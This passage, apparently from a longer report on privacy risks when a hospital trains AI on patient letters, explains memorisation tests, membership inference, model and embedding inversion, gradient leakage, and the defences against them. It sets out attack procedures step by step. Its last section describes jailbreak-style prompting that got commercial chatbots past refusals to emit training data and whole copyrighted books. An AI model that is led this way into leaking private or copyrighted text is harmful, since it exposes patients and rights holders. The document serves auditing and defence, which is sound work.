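A model can also reproduce the content of its training data in different words. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, studied this with computer code, because running two programs can show whether they do the same thing. They gave four models the openings of functions from their training data and had an AI agent run the completed functions on about ten inputs. The models reproduced between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions with different text but largely the same behaviour, while a similar model that hadn't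 trained on that data failed to reproduce them. Comparing the text would have missed more than 90% of the functions that this method flagged. Hospital letters can't be run like code, but a model that has learned a patient's diagnosis could similarly state it in a new sentence.

A model may still have memorised a letter that doesn't pass the test, because the test limits the number of false alarms but not the number of misses. A different prompt might make the model reproduce the letter, as longer prompts often did in Li and colleagues' experiment. Researchers have also extracted training text from a commercial chatbot by prompting it. Even if a model never reproduces a letter, membership inference may reveal that the letter was in its training data.

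### Testing the hospital's letters

This test is easiest to prepare before training. The hospital can pick 999 patients at random, keep all their letters out of the training set and use one letter from each as a control. It should choose patients instead of individual letters because follow-up letters repeat earlier ones. If one letter about a patient went into training and the next became a control, the control would contain training text and raise the threshold. The hospital should also check the highest-scoring controls for copied passages, for example from a relative's letter.

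If the model has already been trained on every letter, the hospital can use newer letters as controls. This is riskier, because a new template or drug could make them harder to predict than the old ones. The threshold would then be too low, so ordinary letters would appear to be memorised. A supplier that wants to play down leakage may be tempted to choose unusually predictable controls, which make the threshold too high.

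For passages of ordinary text, 50 tokens is a sensible length, but a match that long isn't necessarily harmful. Li and colleagues examined 400 matches of 50 tokens from a model trained on clinical guidelines, and 192 of them were the same website disclaimer. A hospital's letters also contain boilerplate, such as advice on how to change an appointment, so the hospital should choose passages that contain something about the patient.

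A name or a diagnosis is much shorter than 50 tokens, so it needs a different score. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues score only the sensitive words and check that the prompt doesn't already contain them. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on medical cases, each with an invented patient identifier, then gave them only the identifier and asked for the diagnosis. A model could answer reliably only if it had memorised which patient had which diagnosis. The hospital could run the same test with a patient's name and date of birth, which a neighbour might know.

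Common diagnoses would still get high scores, because they are good guesses for anyone. To correct for this, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divide the records into two halves and train a model on each. For every sensitive token, they subtract the logarithm of the probability under the model that didn't see the record from the logarithm under the one that did, then average the results:

score = average of (log *p*(trained on the record) − log *p*(trained on the other half))

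Suppose one model gives "type 2 diabetes" a probability of 40% per token and the other gives it 38%. The score is 0.05, so the first model has learned almost nothing specific to this patient. If they give a rare diagnosis 20% and 0.1%, the score is 5.3. The hospital can then run the matched comparison on these scores, using patients whom neither model trained on as controls. But each model learns from only half of the letters. If the hospital later trains a model on all of them, the test result describes its training method rather than the model its doctors use.

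Suppose the hospital tests 50-token passages from 1,000 randomly chosen training letters against its 999 controls, at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 60 letters pass. About 1% should pass even if the model had memorised nothing, so the hospital estimates that the model has memorised passages from 5% of the letters. Given the sample size, the true figure could plausibly be between about 3.6% and 6.7%.

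The hospital then works out how many of these passages a member of staff could extract. With 10,000 tries, a passage needs a probability of about 0.03% per try to have a 95% chance of appearing. If 8 of the 60 reach that level, the hospital can say that someone who has the 50 tokens before one of these passages, and makes 10,000 random tries, could probably extract the next 50 tokens word for word from about 0.8% of the letters, or around 800 of the 100,000. This estimate doesn't cover near-copies, other prompts or cleverer searches, so the real number could be higher.

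If none of the 1,000 reaches that level, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of the letters have a tested passage that someone could extract this way. That still allows for up to about 300 letters, so the hospital can't say that its model contains no patient data. Those letters could easily belong to the patients with the most unusual histories. The hospital should therefore test patients with rare diagnoses as a separate group, with controls whose diagnoses are just as rare.

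## Testing whether a person's record was used in training

If a hospital fine-tuned a model only on letters from its HIV clinic, anyone who learned that a patient's letter was in the training data would also learn the patient's diagnosis. The same discovery may reveal little if the letters came from a large general hospital, because so many people have been patients there. Knowing that a patient's record was used in training can also reveal where they receive care, as *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out.

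The attacker must already know something about the patient. In most published tests, the attacker has the exact record and tries only to find out whether the model was trained on it. If that record is a letter from an HIV clinic, the attacker learns nothing new, because the letter already shows that the person is a patient there. The attack is dangerous when the attacker has something less revealing, such as routine blood results, and finding that the clinic used them for training would link the patient to the clinic.

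### The likelihood-ratio attack

Models usually have a lower loss, a measure of how badly they predict a text, on letters they have trained on. But predictable letters have a low loss anyway. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, corrects for this by comparing models that did and didn't train on the same record:

1. The attacker gathers data similar to the target model's training data and trains many "shadow models" on random parts of it. About half of them train on the letter in question.
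2. The attacker measures the letter's loss under each shadow model, then fits one bell curve to the losses from models that trained on the letter and another to the rest.
3. The attacker measures the letter's loss under the target model and reads off the height of each curve at that point.
4. The ratio of the two heights is the score. If it exceeds a threshold, the attacker concludes that the target model trained on the letter.

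Suppose the loss averages 2.3 in models that trained on the letter and 2.5 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. A loss of 2.25 from the target model is then about 20 times as likely if the model trained on the letter as if it did not. Against image classifiers, attackers usually replace the loss with log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the model's confidence in the correct label, because these scores fit a bell curve better than losses do.

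### From a score to an accusation

If only 1% of the people the attacker is considering are members, a ratio of 20 raises the chance that the letter is a member from 1% to about 17%, so it probably still isn't one.

The same problem affects whole lists of names. Suppose a region has 1,000,000 people, the clinic's model was trained on 10,000 of them, and an attack has a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack correctly identifies 1,000 patients but wrongly flags 990 of the other 990,000 people. The table shows how this changes when members make up more of the population.

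| Members among 1,000,000 people | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 1,000 | 990 | 50.3% |
| 100,000 (10%) | 10,000 | 900 | 91.7% |
| 500,000 (50%) | 50,000 | 500 | 99.0% |

Most researchers test attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the last row. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues objected in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) that members are often a small minority.

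Overall accuracy doesn't show this. With 10,000 members, the attack classifies 99.0% of the population correctly, but labeling everyone a non-member would be just as accurate. A low false-positive rate matters much more. If the attacker could reduce that rate to 0.01% and still identify 10% of members, they would wrongly name only 99 people, and 91% of the people they named would be members.

An attacker can also start from a shortlist, such as colleagues seen walking into the clinic, which gives far better odds than 1 in 100. Even a list that is half right can do harm, because it raises the apparent chance that a person on it has HIV from 1% to 50%, and an employer may act on that.

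### Defences that looked private on average

Aerni and colleagues needed 20,000 models to measure how exposed each picture was. To test defences with fewer models, they planted 500 canaries that imitated the most exposed records. They trained 64 models per defence, each with a random half of the canaries in its training data. For each defence, this gave 16,000 cases in which a model hadn't trained on a canary, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% meant 16 false alarms.

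The canaries were mostly pictures with random wrong labels, which a model can learn only by memorising them. Using the 500 most exposed real pictures instead would have understated the risk, because exposure falls steeply after the first few. An attack on an undefended model identified only 63% of those 500.

Besides HAMP and SELENA, the study tested three defences:

- RelaxLoss stops the model from fitting its training data too closely by keeping the loss above a set floor.
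- Data-free distillation trains the final model only on synthetic pictures, so it never sees a real one. It looked like one of the most private defences on average, but the attack caught 72.2% of the mislabelled canaries, the second-worst result of the five.
- Self-supervised learning learns mainly from pictures without labels, so wrong labels hardly affect it. Aerni and colleagues switched to unusual pictures from another collection and caught up to 65% of them, though this attack needed access to part of the model's internals.

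Aerni and colleagues then compared all five with DP-SGD, the standard way to train a model with differential privacy. It limits how much each record can influence a training step and adds random noise. The designers of the five defences had compared them only with versions of DP-SGD that classified at most 80% of pictures correctly. Aerni's team tuned it to reach 91%, with so little noise that its mathematical guarantee became meaningless. The attack still detected at least 5.5 times as many canaries under the other defences of similar accuracy as under this version. A version tuned for 88% accuracy leaked about a tenth as much as HAMP, the best of the five.

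DP-SGD also failed to give reasonable protection when tuned to around 92% accuracy, so some leakage may be unavoidable at high accuracy on this task. A supplier with an unproven defence should at least show that it protects records better than a well-tuned DP-SGD model of the same accuracy. With enough noise, differential privacy also sets a mathematical limit on how well any membership attack can work.

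Later studies confirm that an attack's average success rate can hide people who are exposed. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that Knolle and colleagues found near-perfect attack success for some patients in medical models. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) found that outliers can remain exposed even in models that work well on new data.

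The exact rates are less certain. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual way of training shadow models exaggerates leakage. Researchers draw every training set from one fixed collection, often taking half of it. Because the sets overlap, the models vary less than they would with fresh data, which makes the two bell curves look too narrow. Taking half of the collection roughly halves the variance, and Aerni and colleagues trained their 20,000 models this way. If the correction applied in full and the curves were equally wide, the true-positive rate for their most exposed picture would fall from 99.9% to about 90%, still far above the 4% average.

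A single attack can miss many of the records used in training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, found that different attacks identify largely different training records, as do repeated runs of the same attack with different random settings. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, combining several attacks and runs identified five times as many CIFAR-10 training records as the best single attack.

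### Flawed tests on language models

Outsiders rarely know exactly what a large language model was trained on, so many researchers have used old texts as members and texts written after the training data ended as non-members. WikiMIA, a widely used test, compares Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after 2023. A program could tell these apart by recent names and events, without using the model. Attacks have scored well on such tests but often barely beat guessing when both groups come from the same source.

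These studies usually report the AUC, which is the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Like accuracy, the AUC is an average, so it is a poor measure of performance at a very low false-positive rate.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a fairer test from the public training data of OLMo 2. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. They discarded non-members that shared a fifth or more of their short word sequences with the training data. As a check, they trained a simple program to guess membership from the words alone, and it did no better than chance.

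The best two of 18 attacks reached an average AUC of only 0.68. One of them, Zlib, is among the oldest and simplest, and compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. When the researchers stopped matching the two groups, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, and some fell. On one collection of web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised one attack's AUC by 0.29 and lowered Zlib's by 0.31, so a flawed test can make a leaky model look safe.

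The attacks detected some kinds of text much more easily than others. The more effective attacks averaged 0.86 on problems from purpose-built mathematics datasets and 0.59 on everything else, and repetition in the training data didn't explain the difference. A hospital therefore can't assume that a low average for web text applies to its letters.

Choosing members at random avoids mismatched groups. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, did this with web text. They trained more than 4,000 models, the largest with about a billion weights, to run LiRA on a larger scale than anyone had before. The attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained once on a typical amount of data. In one small model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797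 after ten. Fine-tuning often takes several passes, so a hospital's fine-tuned model may be more exposed than a general one. Direct evidence from medicine is still limited. Nemecek (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, reports "limited but measurable" leakage in preliminary results.

Hayes and colleagues also found that 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores in one model had been used in training, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. None of the 713 was realistically extractable, since even the easiest would have needed about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success. A hospital therefore has to test for membership inference and extraction separately.

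### Is membership inference a practical threat?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that these attacks are weak threats under realistic conditions. In their view, an attack is a genuine threat only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The training data could give away something sensitive about an identifiable person.
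- The model doesn't overfit, which they define as being at most 10 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data.
- The model is within 5% of the best available accuracy, so that someone might actually use it.
- At least 95% of accusations are correct when 10% of candidates are members.
- The attacker can afford it.

One review covered 13 well-known attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Only 16 combinations met the condition on correct accusations. Of the 37 with enough reported data to judge overfitting, seven met the conditions on both overfitting and accuracy. No attack met all the conditions.

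Experiments from the same group had similar results. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, gave the attacker 256 shadow models but used standard methods to stop the target model from overfitting. They also made the attacker choose the threshold from the shadow models, since a real attacker doesn't know which records the target trained on. When at most 10% of the candidate records had been used in training, the share of correct accusations often fell well below the near-perfect levels of earlier tests. The records flagged at very low false-positive rates also changed from run to run, although the ranking of records by score was steadier.

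This evidence supports the claim that an outsider would struggle to compile a reliable list of members from a well-trained model, but it doesn't show that every patient is safe. Many of the attacks in the review failed because their inventors had tested them on poor models or left out key figures, so nobody knows how well they would work against good models. The review covers only classifiers and leaves language models to future work. It counts any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally demanding, which is reasonable for a frontier language model but not for a small classifier that a hospital could train in an hour.

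Jebreel and colleagues also argue that membership rarely proves anything about a person. If the training set covers only part of a population, someone else might match the details the attacker knows, and if it covers everyone, membership is already known. This argument is stronger for shopping records than for detailed hospital letters, which rarely fit two people. It also doesn't remove the danger for the HIV clinic, where membership reveals the diagnosis. They acknowledge that such cases exist.

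Some researchers conclude that differential privacy often reduces accuracy too much for the protection it gives. Khalil and colleagues' experiments on shopping records give this view some support. Ordinary measures against overfitting reduced the largest margin by which the attacker's true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate from 13.9 to 3.7 percentage points, while the model's accuracy barely changed, from 87.5% to 87.1%. Differential privacy reduced the margin to 0.7 points, but accuracy fell to 61.2%. These margins are averages, so they don't show that the ordinary measures protect outliers.

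Other researchers value membership inference mainly as a way to audit models. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) describes it as a measure of practical risk and a bound on the success of other attacks. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the disagreement by distinguishing auditors from real attackers. An auditor knows which records the model trained on and can use this to tune the attack, while a real attacker has to estimate the best settings from other data. An audit can therefore find more leakage than an outsider could exploit.

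That makes audits useful for finding exposed patients before a model's release, but they don't measure practical risk directly. They also don't establish the worst case, since Wang and colleagues showed that another attack may catch members that the best one misses. A low score therefore limits what other attacks could achieve only if the auditor used the best possible attack on the most exposed records, which is hard to know. For the HIV clinic, a high score for even a few unusual patients would be a good reason not to release the model, even if an attack couldn't produce a reliable list of the whole region's patients.

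## Reconstructing records from models and embeddings

In model inversion, unlike in membership inference, the attacker doesn't have the record and tries to reconstruct it from the model or something the model produced.

In 2014, Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues described the first inversion attack, on a model that suggested doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's genes, age and other details. An attacker who knows a patient's actual dose and all their details except one gene can enter each possible version of that gene and compare the model's suggestions with the actual dose, giving extra weight to common versions. If the patient takes 20 mg a week, and the model suggests 21 mg for one version and 35 mg for the others, the patient probably has the first version.

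This attack can expose a patient's gene even if the model has memorised nothing about that patient. The link between gene and dose holds for people in general, so the attack also works on patients whose records the developer never used for training.

In 2015, Fredrikson and two colleagues attacked face-recognition models, which take a photo and return a confidence score for each name they were trained on. The attacker starts with a blank image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the score for one name. This produced blurred but sometimes recognisable faces from small models, but it tends to produce what looks like random noise from larger ones.

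### Searching for a face

Newer attacks avoid the noise by using an image generator trained on public photos. The generator turns a list of numbers, *w*, into a realistic face, *G*(*w*), and changing the numbers changes the face. The attacker searches for the *w* that minimises

−log *P*(*y* | *G*(*w*)) + λ*L*(*w*)

Here *P*(*y* | *G*(*w*)) is the target model's confidence that the face belongs to person *y*, so the first term shrinks as this confidence rises. *L*(*w*) penalizes unrealistic faces, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

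Suppose a hospital's doors open when a model recognises a member of staff, and an engineer leaves with a copy of the model. With that copy and a large collection of strangers' photos, the engineer could run this search for each employee's name. At best, the search would produce a face resembling the employee rather than one of the hospital's training photos, but this would still be a breach because each name belongs to one person.

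If the hospital had instead trained a model to sort X-rays into "pneumonia" and "healthy", the same search would produce a typical pneumonia X-ray. The image might look convincing, but it would show features shared by thousands of patients and wouldn't identify any of them. "Reconstructed training data" can therefore mean either a typical member of a category or an actual record, such as a letter that a language model repeats word for word.

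### Why measured leakage can be both too high and too low

Researchers usually score these attacks with a second face-recognition model, trained on the same private photos as the target model. An attack counts as a success if the second model identifies the correct person from the reconstructed image.

In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) re-examined 27 combinations of attack, model and data, nearly all involving faces. They showed Google's Gemini 2.0 each reconstruction beside four real photos of the target and asked whether they all showed the same person. On pairs of real photos, Gemini had recognised 94% of the matches and wrongly accepted 4% of the mismatches.

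| Attack | What the generator learned from | Success on the usual test | Success according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | Public photos | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI | Public photos | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI | Faces in works of art | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLG-MI | Other people's photos from the target's own collection | 98.7% | 73.7% |

Gemini's figure stayed below 80% in every combination. In the last row, the usual test passed 99% of the reconstructions that Gemini had rejected.

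The search favors any image that raises the target model's confidence, even through patterns a person wouldn't notice. An evaluator trained on the same task and photos tends to respond to the same patterns. When Ho and colleagues checked this with the PPA attack, one evaluator labeled 89% of the reconstructions that didn't resemble the target person as that person, but it matched ordinary photos of strangers to a randomly chosen name only 0.9% of the time.

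Smith, Torp and Breuer, in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that tests can overstate how well a defence protects privacy. Researchers often test defences by running the standard attack, PPA, with its published settings, even when the defence interferes with the attack's search. Smith and colleagues replaced the formula that guides the search and made its initial steps ten times larger. Against NegLS, which had seemed one of the most private defences, the success rate rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Against Trap-MID, it rose from 40.1% to 87.3%, higher than the 82.3% that the standard attack achieved on an undefended model.

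The two findings are compatible because a success rate depends both on how well the attacker searches and on who judges the results. Ho and colleagues found that the usual judge is too lenient, and Smith and colleagues found that the usual search is too weak. Even if only a third of the successes in the adaptive attack on NegLS really resembled their targets, the true rate would be about 23%. That is more than twice the standard attack's rate, even counting all of its successes as genuine. Attack papers can therefore overstate how much an undefended model leaks, and defence papers can overstate how much their defences reduce the leak.

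A stronger search might also produce more images that merely fool the evaluator. Smith and colleagues' data suggest this isn't the whole explanation, since a separate face-recognition model also measured the new NegLS reconstructions as closer to the real photos, with the average distance falling from 1.217 to 0.796.

The usual evaluator can also understate an attack's success. Smith and colleagues scored the same reconstructions with an evaluator trained to withstand tampered images, which makes it rely more on visible features. The success rate fell from 82.3% to 46.3% for the undefended model, but rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for a target model also trained to withstand tampering. Across the defences and training methods they tested, models that were harder to fool generally leaked more recognisable faces. A hospital that trains its door system to withstand doctored photos may therefore make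 its employees' faces easier to reconstruct.

To test that system, the hospital should let the attacker adapt the search and then have human judges assess the reconstructions. It could show each judge a reconstruction and photos of ten similar-looking employees, including the target. A judge who learned nothing from the reconstruction would pick the right person about 10% of the time.

### Turning embeddings back into text

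A hospital may pay a company to host an index of its letters, sending only the embeddings and keeping the letters on its own computers. The host might say that this protects the letters because nobody can read an embedding.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested that idea with an attack called Vec2Text. Given a stolen embedding, it looks for a text whose own embedding points in the same direction:

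1. The attacker runs millions of public texts through the embedding model and trains a second model, the inverter, to guess a text from its embedding.
2. The inverter makes a first guess at the stolen text.
3. The attacker computes the embedding of this guess and compares it with the stolen one.
4. A third model, the corrector, receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them. It writes a revised guess.
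5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4, up to 50 times in the main tests. The best results came from keeping several candidates in each round and discarding those with the least similar embeddings.

The inverter's first guess was never exactly right on 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with an open model called GTR-base. After fifty rounds, the corrector had recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly, and keeping several candidates raised this to 92.0%.

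Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated these tests.

| Embedding model | Length of text | Recovered exactly in 2023 | Recovered exactly in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | About 32 tokens | 60.9% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | About 81 tokens | 8.0% | 8.1% |

The middle row isn't a fair comparison. The original team hadn't released its attack model for short ada-002 texts, so Seputis and colleagues used one built for texts of up to 128 tokens. Their result suggests that an attacker needs a model trained on texts of about the same length as the target texts, but it doesn't refute the original figure.

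Longer passages are harder to recover exactly, but the attacker may still get most of the words. In the 2023 test, reconstructions of 81-token passages scored 84 out of 100 for matching words, although only 8% were perfect. Morris and colleagues also tried the attack on hospital notes into which other researchers had inserted invented names. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only those containing a name. The attack recovered 26% of the notes exactly and 89% of the full names. Its mistakes were often small, such as turning "Rhona Arntson" into "Rhona Arpson".

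Embeddings can also reveal text that has no ordinary meaning, such as passwords. Seputis and colleagues tested ada-002 embeddings of real leaked passwords and recovered 36% of the easy ones and 4% of the hard ones.

Newer commercial models are also vulnerable. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested health-related requests of 60–80 characters and, ignoring capitalization, recovered 47.4% from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 31.6% from Mistral's mistral-embed. They used at most five rounds of correction and kept only one candidate, so a more persistent attacker might recover more. However, the texts were chatbot questions rather than patient records, and they often began with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". On Wikipedia passages of the same length, the rate for OpenAI's model was only 14.4%.

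### What the attacker needs

In all of these tests, the attacker has the embeddings, knows which model produced them and can run other texts through that model. The 2023 and 2026 teams also had to train an inverter and a corrector, which a determined criminal could do. For OpenAI's model, Elaasar and Lopes needed about two and a half days on five graphics cards. Seputis and colleagues downloaded attack models that others had already trained.

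Some later attacks require less. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares six methods and lists two that don't require training a dedicated inverter, only the ability to query the embedding model. Another works without queries if the attacker has a small set of leaked texts with their embeddings. All six require query access, leaked texts with their embeddings, or both.

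Keeping the embedding model's name secret may not help much. Raelijohn and colleagues could tell 13 models apart by sending queries to a search system and noting which documents came back. Their method assumes the attacker has the same documents and can try each model on them, which an outsider couldn't do with private hospital letters. But the hospital's supplier may publish the name.

An attacker with access to the embedding model can also check guesses without inverting the stored embedding. Suppose a stored passage consists of a standard sentence, a patient's name and a diagnosis. The attacker fills in the name, embeds the passage with each of 1,000 diagnoses and looks for the version whose embedding matches the stored one. This is less practical for a long passage, because the attacker would also have to guess the rest of the wording.

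### Noise, rounding and secret keys

Morris and colleagues proposed adding a small random amount to every number in an embedding as a defence. A noise level of 0.01 reduced search quality by only 2% but cut the attack's BLEU score, which measures overlap in words and short phrases, by 87%. Seputis and colleagues saw the same pattern. They also tried rounding each number to one of 256 values, which left search almost unchanged and cut the BLEU score on one collection from 59.1 to 19.0.

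These were fixed attacks, though. The attack models had learned from exact embeddings, and neither team retrained them on noisy or rounded ones.

In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built an attack adapted to defenses that add noise to embeddings. They first explain why the standard attack fails against this noise. Its corrector relies on the difference between the target embedding and the embedding of the current guess, and both are noisy if the system adds fresh noise each time it produces an embedding. For embeddings of 768 numbers, a noise level of 0.01 moves each one by about 0.28 and the difference between them by about 0.39. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks until it is much smaller than the noise.

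The adaptive attack uses a program to remove part of the noise from each embedding before it reaches the inverter and corrector. Such a program normally needs pairs of clean and noisy embeddings for training, but Wang and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones alone. The method requires knowing the noise level, which an attacker can estimate to within about 1% by embedding the same text ten times. The attack's BLEU score was about 2.5 times that of the standard attack, so the earlier tests overstated the protection. The score may still be well below the score without noise, because the standard attack does poorly on noisy embeddings.

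Other defences transform the embeddings with a secret key. One multiplies every embedding by a secret number. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* that an attacker can undo this without knowing the number, by rescaling each embedding to a length of 1.

A secret rotation is harder to undo because it mixes the numbers together. But the server may need the key to search, so someone who breaks into the server can take the key too. In a test on 500 embeddings, *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports that the attack scored 0.073 with the rotation in place, on a scale from 0 to 1 for matching word sequences. After the researchers used the key to undo the rotation, the attack scored 0.215, about the same as with no defence. An attacker may not need the key. According to *SHARD* (2026), one recent attack can align two sets of embeddings using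 a few known pairs of texts and embeddings.

The embeddings in that test came from records that users had supposedly deleted. Some databases only mark an embedding as deleted and leave it in storage, where an attacker can still invert it. A hospital that has to delete a patient's letter must therefore make sure that the embedding is actually deleted too. When *Ghost Vectors* encrypted the embeddings and then destroyed the key, the attack recovered nothing.

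### Storing questions instead of documents

Feng and colleagues propose replacing each document's embedding with the embeddings of ten questions that the document could answer. A language model writes the questions, and a separate table links them to the document. An attacker who inverts an embedding gets a question instead of the document. Feng and colleagues assume that the attacker does not have the table.

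They tested this on ten collections, with each text cut to 32 tokens, and measured how many words the reconstruction shared with the original. The score averaged about 0.91 with no defence, 0.40 with noise and 0.27 with the questions. An attacker who knew about the defence and tried to combine several questions reached 0.34. Unrelated English texts also share words such as "the", so these scores exaggerate how much content the attacker recovers.

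For patient letters, the more serious problem is that a question can itself be sensitive. An attacker who recovers only "Which HIV drugs is Jane Smith taking?" learns her diagnosis. The average score for matching words can be low even when this happens.

Storing embeddings instead of text therefore does not reliably protect the text. Noise and rounding make the text harder to reconstruct, but the hospital should not give its index to a company that it wouldn't trust with the letters.

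To test a particular index, the hospital could write 1,000 letters about invented patients in its usual format and embed them with all its defences switched on. It would give a tester the embeddings, access to the embedding model and a description of the defences, then count the diagnoses the tester recovers. The tester will guess some common diagnoses correctly by luck, so the hospital would also compare each reconstruction with a different patient's letter. If 300 of the 1,000 diagnoses match the correct letter and 120 match the other patient's letter, the embeddings account for roughly 180.

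### Gradients in federated learning

Federated learning lets several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Each hospital uses its own records to calculate how the model's weights should change, and sends only those adjustments, called gradients, to a central server. The gradients can reveal the records they were calculated from, though suppliers often say that the data never leaves the hospital.

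In the simplest case, the server can recover a record by division. Suppose the first step of a model computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* from two values in a patient's record, *x*₁ and *x*₂. If the gradient for *b* is *g*, the gradients for the two weights are *g* × *x*₁ and *g* × *x*₂. If the hospital sends gradients of 0.2 for *b* and 0.6 and 1.0 for the weights, the server can divide the weight gradients by 0.2 to recover the patient's values, 3 and 5.

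Hospitals normally average the gradients over a batch of records, so the same division would give a blend of several patients' records. An attacker can instead start with invented records and adjust them until their average gradient matches the hospital's. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu and colleagues recovered images this way from batches of up to eight. In 2021, Hongxu Yin and colleagues recovered some recognisable photos from batches of up to 48. Text can be easier to recover, because there is a limited number of possible tokens to test. In 2024, Ivo Petrov and colleagues recovered text almost perfectly from batches of up to 128 passages.

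These results depend on the set-up. The server typically sees one participant's gradient from a single training step, and in some of the image attacks it also knew the labels or certain statistics about the batch. Records are harder to recover if each hospital trains for many steps before sending an update, or if encryption lets the server see only the sum of all the hospitals' updates. But a dishonest server can alter the model it sends out so that individual records stand out in the gradients. A supplier's claim should therefore state the batch size, the number of steps between updates and whether the hospitals have to trust the server.

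### Inversion outside research

Evidence about inversion attacks by criminals is poor. Some organisations in IBM's 2026 survey reported them, but those reports don't establish what the attackers reconstructed. The experiments on faces and embeddings used test models and texts that the researchers already had, so they show what an attacker could do but don't measure how often such attacks happen.

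Real cases would be difficult to count because a thief who has copied an index or a model can invert it on their own computer, where the hospital has no logs. The hospital might find out that the embeddings were taken but never learn whether the thief read the letters.

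## Refusals, filters, unlearning and synthetic data

A supplier can stop a model from leaking the hospital's 100,000 letters by cleaning the letters before training, altering the model afterwards, or blocking leaks as the chatbot answers. Blocking leaks is the cheapest option, and suppliers of the large commercial models already do it in two ways, neither of which removes anything from the model's weights. Refusal training rewards a model for declining when a user asks for private or copyrighted text. An output filter is separate software that compares each answer with protected text and withholds any that match.

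Much of the evidence comes from books, because researchers can check a model's output against a published text. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, explains that the purpose of this research is privacy, citing the example of a hospital that trains a model on patient data and releases it. But popular books appear online many times, so a model will usually reproduce much more of a bestseller than of a letter it has seen once.

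### Refusals

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 mentions training the model not to emit training data, according to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, and ChatGPT had probably received similar training. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes prompts that made ChatGPT abandon its chatbot style and emit training data 150 times as often as usual. With about $200 worth of requests, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 different examples, which they checked against ten terabytes of public web text, according to The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*. One example contained a real email address and phone number, which the researchers said happened "rather often", according to Security Affairs' *Researchers devised an attack technique to extract ChatGPT training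 data*.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract whole books. They gave four commercial models the opening of a book and asked for an exact continuation. If a model complied, they kept asking for more. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly, and divided the total by the book's length. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they got these results:

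| Model | Share of the book recovered | Attempts needed to get past a refusal | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team sent automatically altered versions of the request until one worked. GPT-4.1 then stopped at the end of the first chapter, after about 3,200 words. The team recovered more memorised text from it by starting again at each chapter and repeating requests that the model had refused.

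Most experiments on other books recovered 10% or less, although Claude reproduced at least 94% of four books, two of which were out of copyright. As a control, the team tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models got past its opening. That is only one control book, but a model is very unlikely to produce thousands of matching words in the right order by chance.

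Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and warn readers not to rank the models. They told the companies about the problem in September 2025, and three months later the method still worked on some systems. The companies have since released newer models, but these results don't show whether the newer models resist the method better. A supplier that claims they do could repeat the test. For each book with published costs, the continuation requests cost less than $135.

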